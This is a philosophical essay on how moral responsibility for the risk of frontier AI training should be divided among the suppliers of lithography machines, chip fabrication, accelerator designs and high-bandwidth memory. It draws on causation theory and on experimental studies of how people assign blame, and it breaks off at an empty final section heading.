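# How to divide moral responsibility among the necessary suppliers of AI hardware

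## Four stages of AI hardware and the question of responsibility

Frontier training is the training of AI models at the largest scale of computation in use at the time. It needs four kinds of hardware input: machines that print the finest chip patterns, factories that run those machines, designs for chips suited to AI, and memory fast enough to keep the chips busy. Few companies supply each input, and one input has a single supplier. Training at this scale could not happen if any one input were missing. If such training wrongly exposes people to a risk of catastrophe, how much responsibility does each supplier bear?

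Each supplier might be fully responsible, as if it had caused the risk alone. The suppliers might instead split the responsibility equally, or each might bear a larger share the harder it is to replace. Choosing among these answers requires knowing what each supplier provides and who else could provide it.

### From lithography machine to finished module

The history of Nvidia's B300, an accelerator (a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI), starts with a machine from the Dutch company ASML. In such a machine, a laser turns droplets of tin into plasma, which gives off extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), a Russian news report. Mirrors carry the light to a silicon wafer, where it prints the circuit pattern into a light-sensitive coating. The machines are about the size of a school bus and cost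 from $200 million to more than $400 million each, according to TechCrunch's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*, an interview from May 2026. Chipmakers pay this much because the processes behind today's frontier accelerators need features too fine to print economically with longer wavelengths.

ASML remains the only company that sells EUV machines (Bakolia, *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*, late November 2026). The Japanese firms Canon and Nikon compete with it only in the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography (Clingendael, *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power*, 2025). An American startup, Substrate, has raised over $100 million on the claim that it can build a rival machine.

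The most likely second supplier is Chinese, but the progress reported so far consists of light sources, which are only one part of a lithography machine, and a prototype machine that is still far from production. *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* (Jacobs) relayed a Reuters account of this prototype, in Shenzhen, which generates EUV light but had made no working chips. The official target for chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described an EUV prototype without chips, and put Chinese lithography output at five DUV machines a year, against ASML's 130. In October the startup Langdao Silex showed a light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. Experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*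 (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. In late November, *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* reported on another prototype light source, by EUVIC Optics, whose founder says it can already help to inspect chips for defects and develop light-sensitive coatings, though neither use involves printing chips.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told TechCrunch that his company has never shipped an EUV machine to China and that the facts point to little or no progress there. He has an interest in that view. Jacobs notes that Fouquet had also said China would need "many, many years" to reach the stage that the Shenzhen team later turned out to have reached. Still, nobody in these reports claims that a Chinese EUV machine is making chips for sale.

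For the B300, ASML's customer is TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others). TSMC prints Nvidia's circuits onto wafers and cuts the wafers into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Nvidia's design needs a factory that can make it, and very few can. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists TSMC as the only maker of the logic wafers in leading AI chips, and Epoch AI's 2025 data put TSMC at about 90% of the world's advanced-node fabrication. Lahiri's *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* reports newer figures from Counterpoint Research, a market tracker, for the whole foundry business, including older processes. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC had 75% of revenue, Samsung about 6.4% and the Chinese foundry SMIC about 5%. TSMC's share is probably higher at the leading edge.

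Two other companies are trying to make chips of this class for outside customers. Samsung has a 2-nanometre process, but Counterpoint thinks that it must raise its yield (the fraction of chips that work) to win many more advanced orders. In November, Intel's chief executive announced the first outside customer for the company's 18A family of processes. Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC* adds that the customer, whom Intel has not named, will use the 18A-P variant, which entered risk production (an early manufacturing phase) only in June. No public information shows that the order is for an accelerator. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an analysis from early 2026, explains that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years. A company that tries it also risks a product generation on a less proven manufacturer.

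SMIC is a more awkward case because it has no EUV machines, yet Clingendael mentions claims that it has already made circuits in the 5-nanometre class. If the claims are right, such chips can be made without EUV, which is necessary only for making them cheaply and in quantity.

The logic dies exist because Nvidia designed them. Graphics processors began as hardware for video games and turned out to suit AI because they do many calculations in parallel. Nvidia built the CUDA software that let researchers use them for other work. Without accelerator designs, TSMC's factories would make processors for phones and PCs, which would be far too slow for training a frontier model. Epoch AI counts Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon as the four leading American designers, but Clingendael cited estimates of Nvidia's market share as high as 84% in 2025. Google and Amazon make their chips (TPUs and Trainium)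 mainly for their own data centres, so a count of chips on open sale would miss much of their contribution.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the logic dies. It consists of stacks of memory chips, placed close enough to supply the dies with data as fast as they can use it. With ordinary memory, most of the computing power would sit idle. The B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM. Three companies make HBM. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK Hynix and 33% for Samsung, both Korean, and 18% for the American firm Micron (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Samsung may have overtaken SK Hynix since. In October, 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported that the investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung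 and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Bernstein based its estimate on Korean export statistics, not the companies' accounts.

China also has a sizable memory maker, CXMT. It took 9% of revenue in the third quarter from DRAM, the broader type of memory that includes HBM, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). That figure is for DRAM as a whole, and the three established firms account for practically all the HBM revenue in the second-quarter estimates. Memory makers also use EUV machines, and Epoch AI writes that customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's. ASML's work therefore goes into both the logic and the memory of the B300.

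Packaging joins the logic dies and the memory stacks into the finished module. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), they lie side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies roughly sixteen weeks before the finished product ships and packages them with the memory roughly eight weeks before. Intel sells a competing technology, EMIB, and in November it named Microsoft as the technology's first public customer. One could well call packaging a fifth stage, and anyone who wants to divide responsibility equally will have to decide whether it is one.

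### Necessary stages and necessary firms

A stage here is one kind of input, however many firms supply it, and it is necessary if frontier training would not have occurred had nobody supplied that input. A firm is necessary if the training would not have occurred but for that firm's own supply. Lawyers and philosophers call such a firm a but-for contributor.

The two conditions come to the same thing only where a stage has a single supplier and no one else would have stepped in.

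| Stage | Suppliers in late 2026 | Would frontier training have gone ahead without one of them? |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | No, unless someone else had developed the machines |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | Without TSMC, probably not for years |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Yes, whichever one were missing |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Yes, though probably on a smaller scale |

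The question in the last column is about the past, not about what would happen if a firm closed tomorrow. If ASML closed, the accelerators already in data centres would keep running, and TSMC could keep using the ASML machines in its factories, at least until they needed servicing. ASML counts as necessary because those accelerators would not exist without the machines it sold in earlier years. Even that judgement depends on a guess about history. Fouquet says that the light alone took ASML twenty years, when it already had most of the rest of the machine, and nobody can know whether a rival would have persisted if ASML had given up.

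Frontier training requires memory, but it almost certainly does not require SK Hynix in particular. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can each truthfully say that the training would have happened without them. If that were enough to clear each company, no one would be responsible for supplying an input without which the risk would not exist, while ASML would lack the same defence only because nobody else makes what it makes. Much of the disagreement among the three answers is about how to treat this contrast.

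### What "responsible" means

Moral responsibility is a relation between an agent and an outcome that makes it fitting to ask the agent to answer for the outcome. It differs from causal responsibility, the sense in which an earthquake can be responsible for a chip shortage. An agent can be morally responsible without deserving blame. For example, a driver who swerves into a parked car to avoid hitting a child is responsible for the dent but deserves thanks. The duty to compensate follows its own rules. Someone who has lost a million dollars can usually claim only a million in total, however many people wronged her, so whatever one of them pays reduces what the others owe.

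The question about the suppliers concerns moral responsibility, not compensation. Compensation has a fixed total, so it is natural to speak of each supplier's "share" of it. Whether moral responsibility also has a fixed total is disputed, and assuming that it does would rule out the first of the three answers before considering any argument for it.

Moral responsibility comes in degrees, and the philosopher Alex Kaiserman distinguishes three dimensions along which it varies. The causal dimension is how much the agent's act contributed to the outcome. The agential dimension is how far the act was really the agent's own; a kleptomaniac who steals under compulsion is low on it. The epistemic dimension is the link between the outcome and what the agent foresaw or should have foreseen. Kaiserman suggests that an agent need not have expected the exact outcome if it knew, or should have known, that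 its act carried a large enough risk of something of that kind.

The suppliers look much alike on the agential dimension. They all choose to sell, within limits set by governments, such as the export controls that keep ASML's EUV machines out of China. They can differ more on the epistemic dimension. According to Stratechery, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that he had spent three or four months talking to his customers, and to their customers, to make sure that the demand for AI was real before he committed $52 to $56 billion of investment for 2026. TSMC can therefore hardly claim not to know where its chips go. But a supplier can know that its chips go to AI data centres without knowing that what happens there endangers anyone. Google, which trains frontier models itself, is better placed to judge the danger than a company that makes memory.

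These differences would matter in a full verdict on any actual company, but the dispute between the three answers is mostly about the causal dimension. Even if the suppliers were equally free and equally well informed, it would still be unclear whether ASML bears more responsibility than Micron, or whether four necessary contributors each bear less than one would have borne alone.

This analysis assumes that companies are agents that act for reasons and can answer for what they do. Some philosophers reject that assumption and would hold directors and managers responsible instead. The same problem would then arise within a company, since several directors can each be necessary to a decision, just as several suppliers are each necessary to a chip.

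### A wrongful risk, assumed

No AI catastrophe has happened, so if the assumption behind the question is right, the suppliers have contributed mostly to a risk. Imposing a risk on people can wrong them even if no harm results. For example, someone who drives home drunk and hits nobody has still wronged the people on the pavement.

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe with frontier training and *q* the probability without it. The outcome for which the suppliers may be responsible is the added risk, *p* − *q*. An input is necessary for that added risk if, without it, the probability would have been *q*. If a firm's absence would have slowed or shrunk the training without preventing it, the probability without that firm might have been lower than *p* but still higher than *q*. Risk comes in degrees, unlike death in the killings that philosophers usually discuss, so a firm that is not necessary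 for the risk to exist may still have affected its size.

Compensation is mostly irrelevant for now because no one has suffered a loss to compensate, but moral responsibility and blame can apply before any loss occurs.

One premise of the question, that frontier training wrongly imposes this risk, is contested. People who think that the added risk is negligible, or that the expected benefits justify it, will say that the suppliers have done nothing here for which they could deserve blame. They can still read each of the three answers as a claim about the suppliers' responsibility if the training were wrong. The premise also concerns only the training, which AI companies carry out. It does not by itself settle whether a firm acts wrongly when it sells them a machine, a wafer or a stack of memory.

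## Necessary and redundant contributors

If frontier training would have gone ahead without a memory maker, whether that lessens the maker's responsibility depends on what makes an act a cause. The law usually applies the but-for test, under which an act is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The philosopher Sara Bernstein describes this test in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* as the generally accepted standard for moral responsibility too.

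This test gives absurd results in cases much simpler than AI hardware supply, so it is a poor basis for holding ASML responsible and clearing the memory makers.

### Two shooters and fifty-one gardeners

If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would kill him, then neither shot is a but-for cause of his death, because without it he would still have died from the other. If only but-for causes count as causes, neither shot caused his death, even though he died of gunshot wounds.

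*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a real case like this, a siege in London in which three police marksmen hit an armed barrister in the brain, the heart and the liver. According to the post-mortem, each wound could have killed him by itself. An inquest ruled that the marksmen had fired lawfully, which is a good reason not to blame them. But we shouldn't conclude that none of the bullets killed him just because there were several.

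The best-known repair is the NESS test, proposed by the legal scholar Richard Wright. It counts an act as a cause of an outcome if the act is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions. A set is sufficient if its conditions together are enough to bring about the outcome. Every condition in the set must actually have held, but the set may leave out other things that happened.

For the first shooter, the test uses a set of conditions that includes his shot, the clear line of fire and the victim's lack of armour, but not the second shot. Together these conditions are enough for the death. Without the first shot, the others would not be enough, so that shot is a necessary element of the set and the first shooter is a cause. The same reasoning, with the shots exchanged, makes the second shooter a cause. Necessity still matters, but only within a chosen set of actual conditions, not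 within the whole situation.

The test also works for larger groups. Barry and Øverland's *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions* gives the example of Robinson, who lives on a small island in a lake. Fifty-one people shovel garden waste into the lake, the water rises, and Robinson drowns. Forty loads would have been enough to drown him, so Tom, one of the fifty-one, made no difference to whether he drowned. But Tom's load and any thirty-nine others form a sufficient set, which would not be sufficient without Tom's load. The same is true of everyone else's load, so each of the fifty-one people is a cause of Robinson's death.

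The memory makers are in Tom's position. SK Hynix's memory, together with the machines, dies and designs that other firms actually supplied, was enough for some frontier training. The rest of that set would not have been enough for any training without the memory. Micron sells much less, and its output alone might not have been enough for the largest training runs. It is still a cause, because a set can include just enough of Samsung's memory that adding Micron's makes the total sufficient.

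The two tests also give different results when a rival would have supplied an input but did not. Suppose Nikon would have built an EUV machine if ASML had given up. ASML would then fail the but-for test, since the training would have occurred without it. It would still pass the NESS test, because Nikon's machine never existed and every set of actual conditions sufficient for today's accelerators includes ASML's machines. The but-for test therefore gives the same result for a firm whose rivals also supplied the input and a firm whose rivals would have done so only if it had not, though the two may well deserve different treatment.

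Barry and Øverland think the NESS test counts too many people as causes. Suppose Bill and Ben each throw a rock at a window. Bill's rock shatters it, and a moment later Ben's flies through the empty frame. They argue that Ben's throw is a necessary element of a sufficient set, even though he contributed nothing to breaking the window. A defender of the test can reply that Ben's set is incomplete, because his throw would be enough only if the glass were still there when his rock arrived, and it wasn't. This reply seems right to the extent that we can specify every step between an act and its outcome. It also gives the correct result for hardware, because memory that reaches a data centre after a training run has finished is not a cause of that run, even if it would have been suitable.

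### Victim and Hardy Victim

Even if we know that Tom, or Micron, is a cause, we still have to ask whether a redundant cause bears as much responsibility as a necessary one. Bernstein isolates that question with two cases. In Victim, two assassins who know nothing of each other shoot the same person. Both bullets hit, and either alone would have killed him. Hardy Victim is the same except that the target, unknown to either assassin, is so tough that it takes both bullets to kill him. Is each assassin in Victim more responsible for the death than each assassin in Hardy Victim, less responsible, or equally responsible?

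The case for "as much" is that the assassins do the same thing with the same intentions, so if outcomes don't affect blame, nothing relevant distinguishes them. Bernstein rejects this answer because it separates responsibility from what people actually cause. She instead proposes Proportionality, the principle that an agent's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to the agent's actual causal contribution to it.

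Proportionality is plausible, but it is a stronger claim than the idea that supports it, which is that nobody is responsible for a death without having helped to cause it. One can accept that idea and still deny that a smaller contribution means less responsibility. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, for example, holds that several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome. Someone who takes that view can give the first answer and still hold that responsibility requires causation.

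If Proportionality is true, we need to know which pair of assassins contributes more, and Bernstein finds two ideas of causation that give opposite answers. According to the first, a cause *produces* its effect, as one domino knocks over the next by passing energy to it. Each bullet in Victim delivers everything the death requires, while each bullet in Hardy Victim delivers only part of it. So the assassins in Victim contribute more and bear more responsibility.

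The second idea is that an effect *depends* on its cause and would not occur without it. Either assassin in Hardy Victim could have saved the target by holding fire, which neither assassin in Victim could have done. On this reading, the assassins in Hardy Victim contribute more. Bernstein illustrates the point with a case called Soldiers. Five soldiers are ordered to fire a weapon at a group of children, and it launches only if all five press their buttons. Four press, one refuses, and the children live. The soldier who refused seems a hero, because one refusal achieved as much as five would have.

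In Bernstein's other example for this side, a hundred assassins each press a button, and any one press would be enough to send a missile that kills the victim. She reports that many people feel the sheer number of assassins lessens the responsibility of each. But a hundred assassins are both more numerous and more redundant than two. If number alone explains the feeling, it should be just as strong about a hundred soldiers whose presses were all necessary, and the example isn't evidence about redundancy. Soldiers is better evidence, though it concerns praise for holding back, and one still has to infer that those who press deserve correspondingly more blame.

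Bernstein concludes that it is indeterminate whether Proportionality refers to production or dependence, and she doubts that any leading theory of causation can supply the degrees that the principle needs. If dependence counts, ASML contributes more than Micron, because the training depended on ASML. If production counts, ASML does not contribute more by being indispensable, and having competitors does not make a memory maker less of a cause if its output could have sustained the training by itself.

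Anyone who accepts Proportionality must also accept a form of moral luck. Philosophers already argue about two equally careless drivers, only one of whom encounters a pedestrian and kills them. Only that driver is responsible for a death, and the difference is luck. In Bernstein's assassin cases, the target dies either way, and luck affects only how much each assassin contributes, since neither controls how tough the target is. She calls this proportionality luck and finds it in good deeds too. If ten people donate to a famine appeal and five donations would have been enough, it is a matter of luck whose money relieved the hunger.

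The memory makers would be subject to the same luck. Suppose that SK Hynix had been the only company able to make HBM, and that Samsung and Micron then solved their manufacturing problems. The importance of SK Hynix's contribution to later training would change, although its own conduct had not. This is not a strong reason to reject Proportionality for people who accept that the two drivers differ, because the luck is of the same general kind. Luck also plays a smaller part among suppliers than among Bernstein's assassins, who don't know about each other, because a supplier can know whether it has competitors. ASML, for example, knows that nobody else sells EUV machines.

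### How people judge members of a team

Much of this argument rests on intuitions about assassins, but psychologists have also used team games to test how people in general assign responsibility. In the earliest of these experiments, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, had participants count triangles in complicated diagrams as members of a team with three computer players. Different groups of participants played under different rules for combining individual answers into a team result, and their ratings of each player's responsibility varied with the rule.

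That could still be because people divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed. The next experiment, in *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012), separated the two explanations. In one of the games, a team won only if players C and D both succeeded and at least one of A and B did. B was thus a substitute for A, and C was a complement, whose success was useless unless A or B also succeeded. The experimenters compared two losses in which three of the four players had failed. Participants blamed A more when only C had succeeded than when only B had. If they had simply split the blame among three people, A's share would have been the same in both losses.

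Lagnado and colleagues then ran the experiment most relevant to necessary and redundant contributors, in which 40 people recruited online judged contestants in an imaginary game show. Each contestant had to click a set number of times, within a time limit, on a dot that moved after every click. Teams differed in size and in their rule for winning. Some needed every player to succeed, some needed only one, and some had a mixture of these rules. Before seeing any results, participants rated how critical player A was for the team's outcome. They then saw the results of 36 games and rated how responsible A was for each, using a slider from "not at all" (scored 0) to "very much" (scored 100).

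The researchers explain the ratings with two notions. *Pivotality* concerns what happened. A player is pivotal if a different result from that player would have changed the team's result. A player who is not pivotal is closer to being pivotal when fewer teammates' results would have to change first. *Criticality* is how much people could expect beforehand that the team's success would depend on the player, given the rule. Both are high for a necessary contributor.

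Pivotality made a large difference to responsibility ratings when the rule stayed the same. In one set of games, the team lost every time and A was among those who failed. A's average responsibility rating was 48 when two other results would have had to change before A's mattered, and 58 when one would have had to change. In two games where A's failure was decisive, it was 82 and 90. People therefore held A much less responsible for a redundant failure than for a decisive one, but still considerably responsible.

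Criticality also affected A's rating. The experimenters compared pairs of losses in which A was equally far from being pivotal but the rules differed. When the rule made A's success indispensable, A's rating rose from 31 to 54 in one pair and from 25 to 66 in another.

The two notions can also conflict, because a rule that makes successes necessary makes failures redundant:

| Rule for winning | Everyone succeeds and the team wins | Everyone fails and the team loses |
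|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | Each success is redundant | Each failure is necessary for the loss |
| All must succeed | Each success is necessary | Each failure is redundant |

After wins, participants held A more responsible when all had to succeed. This matches the view that the assassins in Hardy Victim bear more responsibility than those in Victim. After losses by four-player teams, participants again held A more responsible when all had to succeed, even though A's failure was then redundant, since the team would have lost anyway. If people cared only about whether the actual outcome depended on A, they should have held A less responsible for these losses when all had to succeed. Apparently they also judged A by the role the rule had assigned in advance.

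In *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, Lagnado and Gerstenberg report that a weighted mixture of criticality and closeness to pivotality correlated with the ratings at 0.90 over all 36 games, accounting for 81 per cent of the variation. Closeness to pivotality alone correlated at 0.77, and criticality alone at 0.67. A cruder mixture of criticality and the plain but-for test did almost as well as the first, at 0.89. The evidence that people distinguish finely between degrees of redundancy is therefore weak, though there is much better evidence that they reduce a redundant contributor's responsibility without removing it.

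People regard a player as more critical when both players must succeed than when one success is enough, even if the player's chance of being pivotal is the same. Lagnado and Gerstenberg imagine Sarah and Jim voting on a bill, with Jim equally likely to vote for or against it. If the bill needs both votes, Sarah's is pivotal when Jim votes for it. If it needs only one, hers is pivotal when he votes against it. Her chance of being pivotal is one half either way. A later paper, *Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023), suggests that people judge the two cases differently because they consider only the outcomes in which the group succeeds. If the bill needs both votes, Sarah's is pivotal every time it passes. If it needs one, and Sarah is also equally likely to vote either way, the bill can pass in three equally likely ways, and her vote is pivotal in only one of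 them. When the researchers also varied the players' skill, this model best fit the judgements of 50 participants, and no other model was the best fit for more than nine.

The suppliers resemble a team under a mixed rule, in which ASML and at least one of three memory makers must succeed. Because they contribute by delivering, they are closer to the teams that won, and people who judged them as they judged those teams would rate ASML above Micron. Another finding supports the same ranking. Among players whose success was indispensable, A received more credit when three other results would have had to change before A stopped being pivotal (84) than when only one would have had to change (72). ASML's contribution is similarly robust, since it would have mattered just as much if Micron had dropped out.

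This comparison has limits. Nobody in the games did anything wrong, the players all wanted the same thing, and the prize was good for everyone. People may judge firms differently when the joint product is a risk to outsiders. Even if most people think redundancy reduces responsibility, they could be mistaken.

### If no one was necessary

Some philosophers would say that the participants were too hard on redundant contributors. Barry and Øverland set out a sceptical argument based on Frank Jackson's claim that the morality of an act depends on the difference it makes. Tom knows that Robinson will drown whatever Tom does. Shovelling his waste into the lake lets Tom reach some valuables in his garden and leaves nobody worse off, so he has a reason to do it and apparently no reason not to. Robinson has no claim that Tom should refrain, since refraining would not help him. The same is true of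 the other fifty people. If the argument is right, none of the fifty-one wronged Robinson, even though together they drowned him.

The sceptic can also explain why this conclusion feels wrong. We associate flooding lakes with drowning people, and the association persists even in the rare case where one more load does no harm. People can also rarely be sure that their contribution is redundant, and anyone who is unsure has an ordinary reason not to contribute. Barry and Øverland call scepticism a powerful position and do not claim to refute it. They note some evidence that the law also lets redundant contributors off in some cases.

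But if redundancy excused people completely, killers could escape blame by adding an accomplice. Suppose this time that the two assassins in Hardy Victim are partners. Both bullets are necessary, so each assassin is a but-for cause and neither has an excuse. Now suppose they recruit a third, who fires at the same moment. Any two bullets would have been enough, so each of the three can truthfully say that the victim would have died even if he hadn't fired, and all three would be excused.

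Companies can take advantage of this without a guilty motive. A company that buys memory may want a second supplier simply to protect itself against shortages. If SK Hynix were the only maker of HBM and a customer helped Samsung become the second, both makers would be free of responsibility once each could meet the demand alone. With two adequate suppliers at every stage, nobody would bear any responsibility for the hardware, even though the chain would be better able to produce it than before.

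The sceptic might answer that the group is responsible even though no member is. Together the three assassins made a difference, since the victim would have lived if none of them had fired. This answer has some appeal for conspirators who planned a murder, but it is less helpful for SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which are competitors and make no decisions together. It is hard to see who would answer for what the three of them did.

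Barry and Øverland mention another problem for scepticism. Suppose a bystander could still save Robinson, but only by imposing a serious loss on the people with the shovels. It seems permissible to make them bear a greater loss than a passer-by with no connection to the flood. If they are doing nothing wrong, the sceptic must explain why we may make them bear more.

The recruitment argument defeats the claim that redundancy removes all responsibility. Someone could accept it and still hold that redundant contributors bear less responsibility than necessary ones, so that Micron bears less than ASML. But the argument also counts against this milder view if redundancy can reduce responsibility without limit. A third assassin would then reduce each person's responsibility a little, and a thousand more would reduce it almost to nothing.

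### Necessary for what, and by when

Whether a contributor is redundant depends on how one describes the outcome. Barry and Øverland point out that the fifty-one gardeners are redundant only if the outcome is described simply as Robinson drowning. If we describe exactly how the water rose, the redundancy disappears. If they all threw in their waste at the same moment and from the same distance, each contributed about 78 per cent of a load (40/51) to the flood, and the rest was surplus. If they threw it in one after another, the first forty flooded the island and the last eleven contributed nothing.

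Describing the death exactly as it happened is a poor way to rescue the but-for test. The first marksman's bullet then counts as necessary, because without it the barrister would have died of two wounds and not three. Lagnado and colleagues object that the question was whether he died, and small changes in timing or in the number of wounds don't affect that. Such a fine description also counts too many people as contributors. In another of Barry and Øverland's examples, Susanna telephones an arsonist called Al and so delays him in burning down a house. The fire would not have happened precisely as it did without her call, but she did not burn anything down.

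A sensible rule is to describe the outcome only in as much detail as matters to the people who suffer it. The serial numbers on the memory used in frontier training do not matter to anyone at risk, but the scale of the training may. Its date may matter too, because a delay could leave time to make the systems safer. Bernstein also allows that hastening or delaying an outcome is sometimes morally significant.

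Whether a memory maker is necessary therefore depends on how the outcome is described. If the outcome is that someone, at some time, trains a frontier model, none of the three memory makers is necessary. If it is that a particular company trains a particular model this year on accelerators that carry SK Hynix's memory, SK Hynix may well be necessary, because Samsung could not have replaced that much memory at short notice. The outcome can also be described in terms of scale. Without SK Hynix, there would have been fewer accelerators this year and perhaps less training. If less training means less risk, SK Hynix is a but-for contributor to part of the added risk, even if the training would have gone ahead without it on a smaller scale.

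The length of time considered matters just as much, and lithography is the clearest example because installed machines keep working. If ASML stopped selling EUV machines on January 1 but kept servicing the old ones, this would hardly affect models trained that year, so ASML's sales *in that year* are not necessary for them. But a few years later, TSMC would have been unable to expand its EUV capacity as planned, and the largest training runs might be smaller than they otherwise would have been.

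Over a long enough period, ASML may again not be necessary. A rival that started work when ASML stopped selling its machines might have its own in ten or twenty years. ASML would then have been necessary for frontier training during those years, but frontier training could eventually have happened without it.

Every new accelerator needs its own stacks of HBM, which are added late in production. If all three memory makers stopped delivering, the supply of new accelerators would end within months, or as soon as stocks ran out. This would affect training long before a halt in lithography machine sales would, even though ASML has no competitor and each memory maker has two.

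The claim that ASML is necessary for frontier training is incomplete until one specifies the act by ASML, the training run and the date. For example, a machine that ASML ships this month cannot have contributed to any model that already exists.

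## Full responsibility for every contributor

Suppose each of the four stages has a single supplier that nobody could have replaced in time: ASML for lithography, TSMC for fabrication, Nvidia for design and SK Hynix for memory. Each of the four is then necessary for a given training run on a given date. On one view, each is also fully responsible for the added risk.

A supplier is fully responsible for an outcome if it is as responsible as it would have been had it brought about the outcome alone. On this view, ASML is as responsible as a single company would be if it built the lithography machines, ran the factories, designed the accelerators and made the memory. This assumes that ASML and the single company act equally freely and know equally much. The same holds for TSMC, Nvidia and SK Hynix. If we write full responsibility as 1, the four degrees add up to 4, but the sum doesn't measure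 anything, because all four suppliers are responsible for the same outcome.

Full responsibility can still be slight, because the view rules out only the excuse that other suppliers were also needed. If SK Hynix had no way of knowing what customers did with its memory, it would bear little responsibility even if it had made all the other hardware too.

### Zimmerman's argument

Zimmerman defended this view in 1985. Applied to Hardy Victim, where it takes both assassins' bullets to kill the target, his argument runs as follows:

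1. No act brings about an outcome by itself. A lone assassin's shot kills only because the laws of physics hold, nothing blocks the bullet and the victim isn't wearing a bulletproof vest.
2. The lone assassin is fully responsible for the death, even though his shot needed the cooperation of all these conditions.
3. Hardy Victim differs only in that the conditions each shot needs include the other assassin's shot.
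4. There is no reason to think that this difference affects how responsible either assassin is.

Each assassin in Hardy Victim is therefore as responsible as the lone assassin. The same reasoning applies to any number of jointly necessary contributors. ASML's machines contribute to frontier training only if the factory has electricity, tin plasma gives off the right light, and TSMC's engineers run the machines. If ASML's need for electricity doesn't lessen its responsibility, its need for the engineers doesn't either.

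The second step is hard to deny, because otherwise nobody would be fully responsible for anything. The argument depends mostly on the fourth. Indiana University's *Who Is Responsible* argues for a similar claim, starting with two killers who plan a murder together. Each relies on the other as he might rely on the mechanism of a gun, or on gravity when he pushes someone off a cliff, so each is as responsible as if he had acted alone. Otherwise, killers could again escape blame by recruiting helpers, such as a million people who each drop one grain of sand into the pit where a rival is trapped.

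This argument is most convincing for people who rely on each other, unlike the strangers in Hardy Victim. The suppliers are in between. They have no shared plan to endanger anyone, but ASML would hardly build such expensive machines without expecting chipmakers to run them, and Nvidia's designs are useless unless someone can manufacture them. The comparison with a gun's mechanism therefore fits the suppliers better than it fits strangers.

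There is also evidence against the fourth step. *Joint Responsibility without Individual Control* (Björnsson 2010) introduces cases in which several agents seem jointly responsible for an outcome that none of them controls. If natural causes replaced the other agents, the remaining agent would not seem responsible. Robinson's island illustrates this, though the example isn't Björnsson's. If a landslide had thrown fifty loads of soil into the lake, it would be odd to hold Tom responsible for the drowning because he added one more. It is less odd if fifty other gardeners added those loads.

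So it can matter whether the cooperating conditions are other people's acts. But in these cases other agents' involvement makes a person more responsible, so the cases don't support a supplier who cites the others as an excuse. ASML also has control that Björnsson's agents lack, since by assumption the training would not have happened without its machines. His cases are more relevant to the three actual memory makers, none of which could have prevented the training alone.

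### The pie fallacy

People who resist Zimmerman's conclusion often assume that every outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility, so the more one person bears, the less is left for the others. Kaiserman calls this the *pie fallacy*. He replaces it with *Individualism*, the principle that how responsible an agent is for an outcome depends entirely on facts about the agent, the outcome and the relations between them.

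Other people can still bring those facts about. If someone secretly gives a man a drug that makes him violent, the man is not responsible for the harm he does, because he cannot control himself. The poisoner caused that lack of control, but it would excuse the man just as much if an illness had caused it.

Kaiserman uses a case called Victim to argue against the pie, the idea that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to divide. Two assassins fire at once, and either bullet would have been enough to kill the victim. The first assassin's bullet does the same thing to the victim as it would if he had fired alone, so Kaiserman concludes that he is equally responsible either way. If the amount were fixed, he would be less responsible because a stranger also fired.

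Not everyone will share this intuition. Participants in Lagnado and colleagues' game-show experiment held players less responsible when their failures were redundant. But one can think that redundancy lessens responsibility without thinking that responsibility has a fixed total, and people don't seem to assume one when they assign blame. In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues told 144 online participants about an oil spill involving three companies with invented names. They rated each company's blame from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("entirely"). The company that had made the decisions averaged 78.81, the one that had installed the rig 60.80 and the rig's owner 46.49, which adds up to 186. The same participants later divided exactly 100 per cent of the blame among the companies, but the survey required that total.

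These ratings don't support full responsibility for everyone, since the owner was rated below the midpoint of the scale. Rejecting the idea that responsibility has a fixed total doesn't establish it either, because four necessary suppliers could then each bear a degree of 1, 0.6 or 0.25.

Individualism is also weaker than it sounds, because it is compatible with the idea that a supplier is less responsible if a rival would have replaced it. Although this may seem to be a fact about the rival, "the outcome would have occurred without this supplier" describes a relation between the supplier and the outcome, and one can state it without mentioning anybody else.

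### Kaiserman's exception for joint causes

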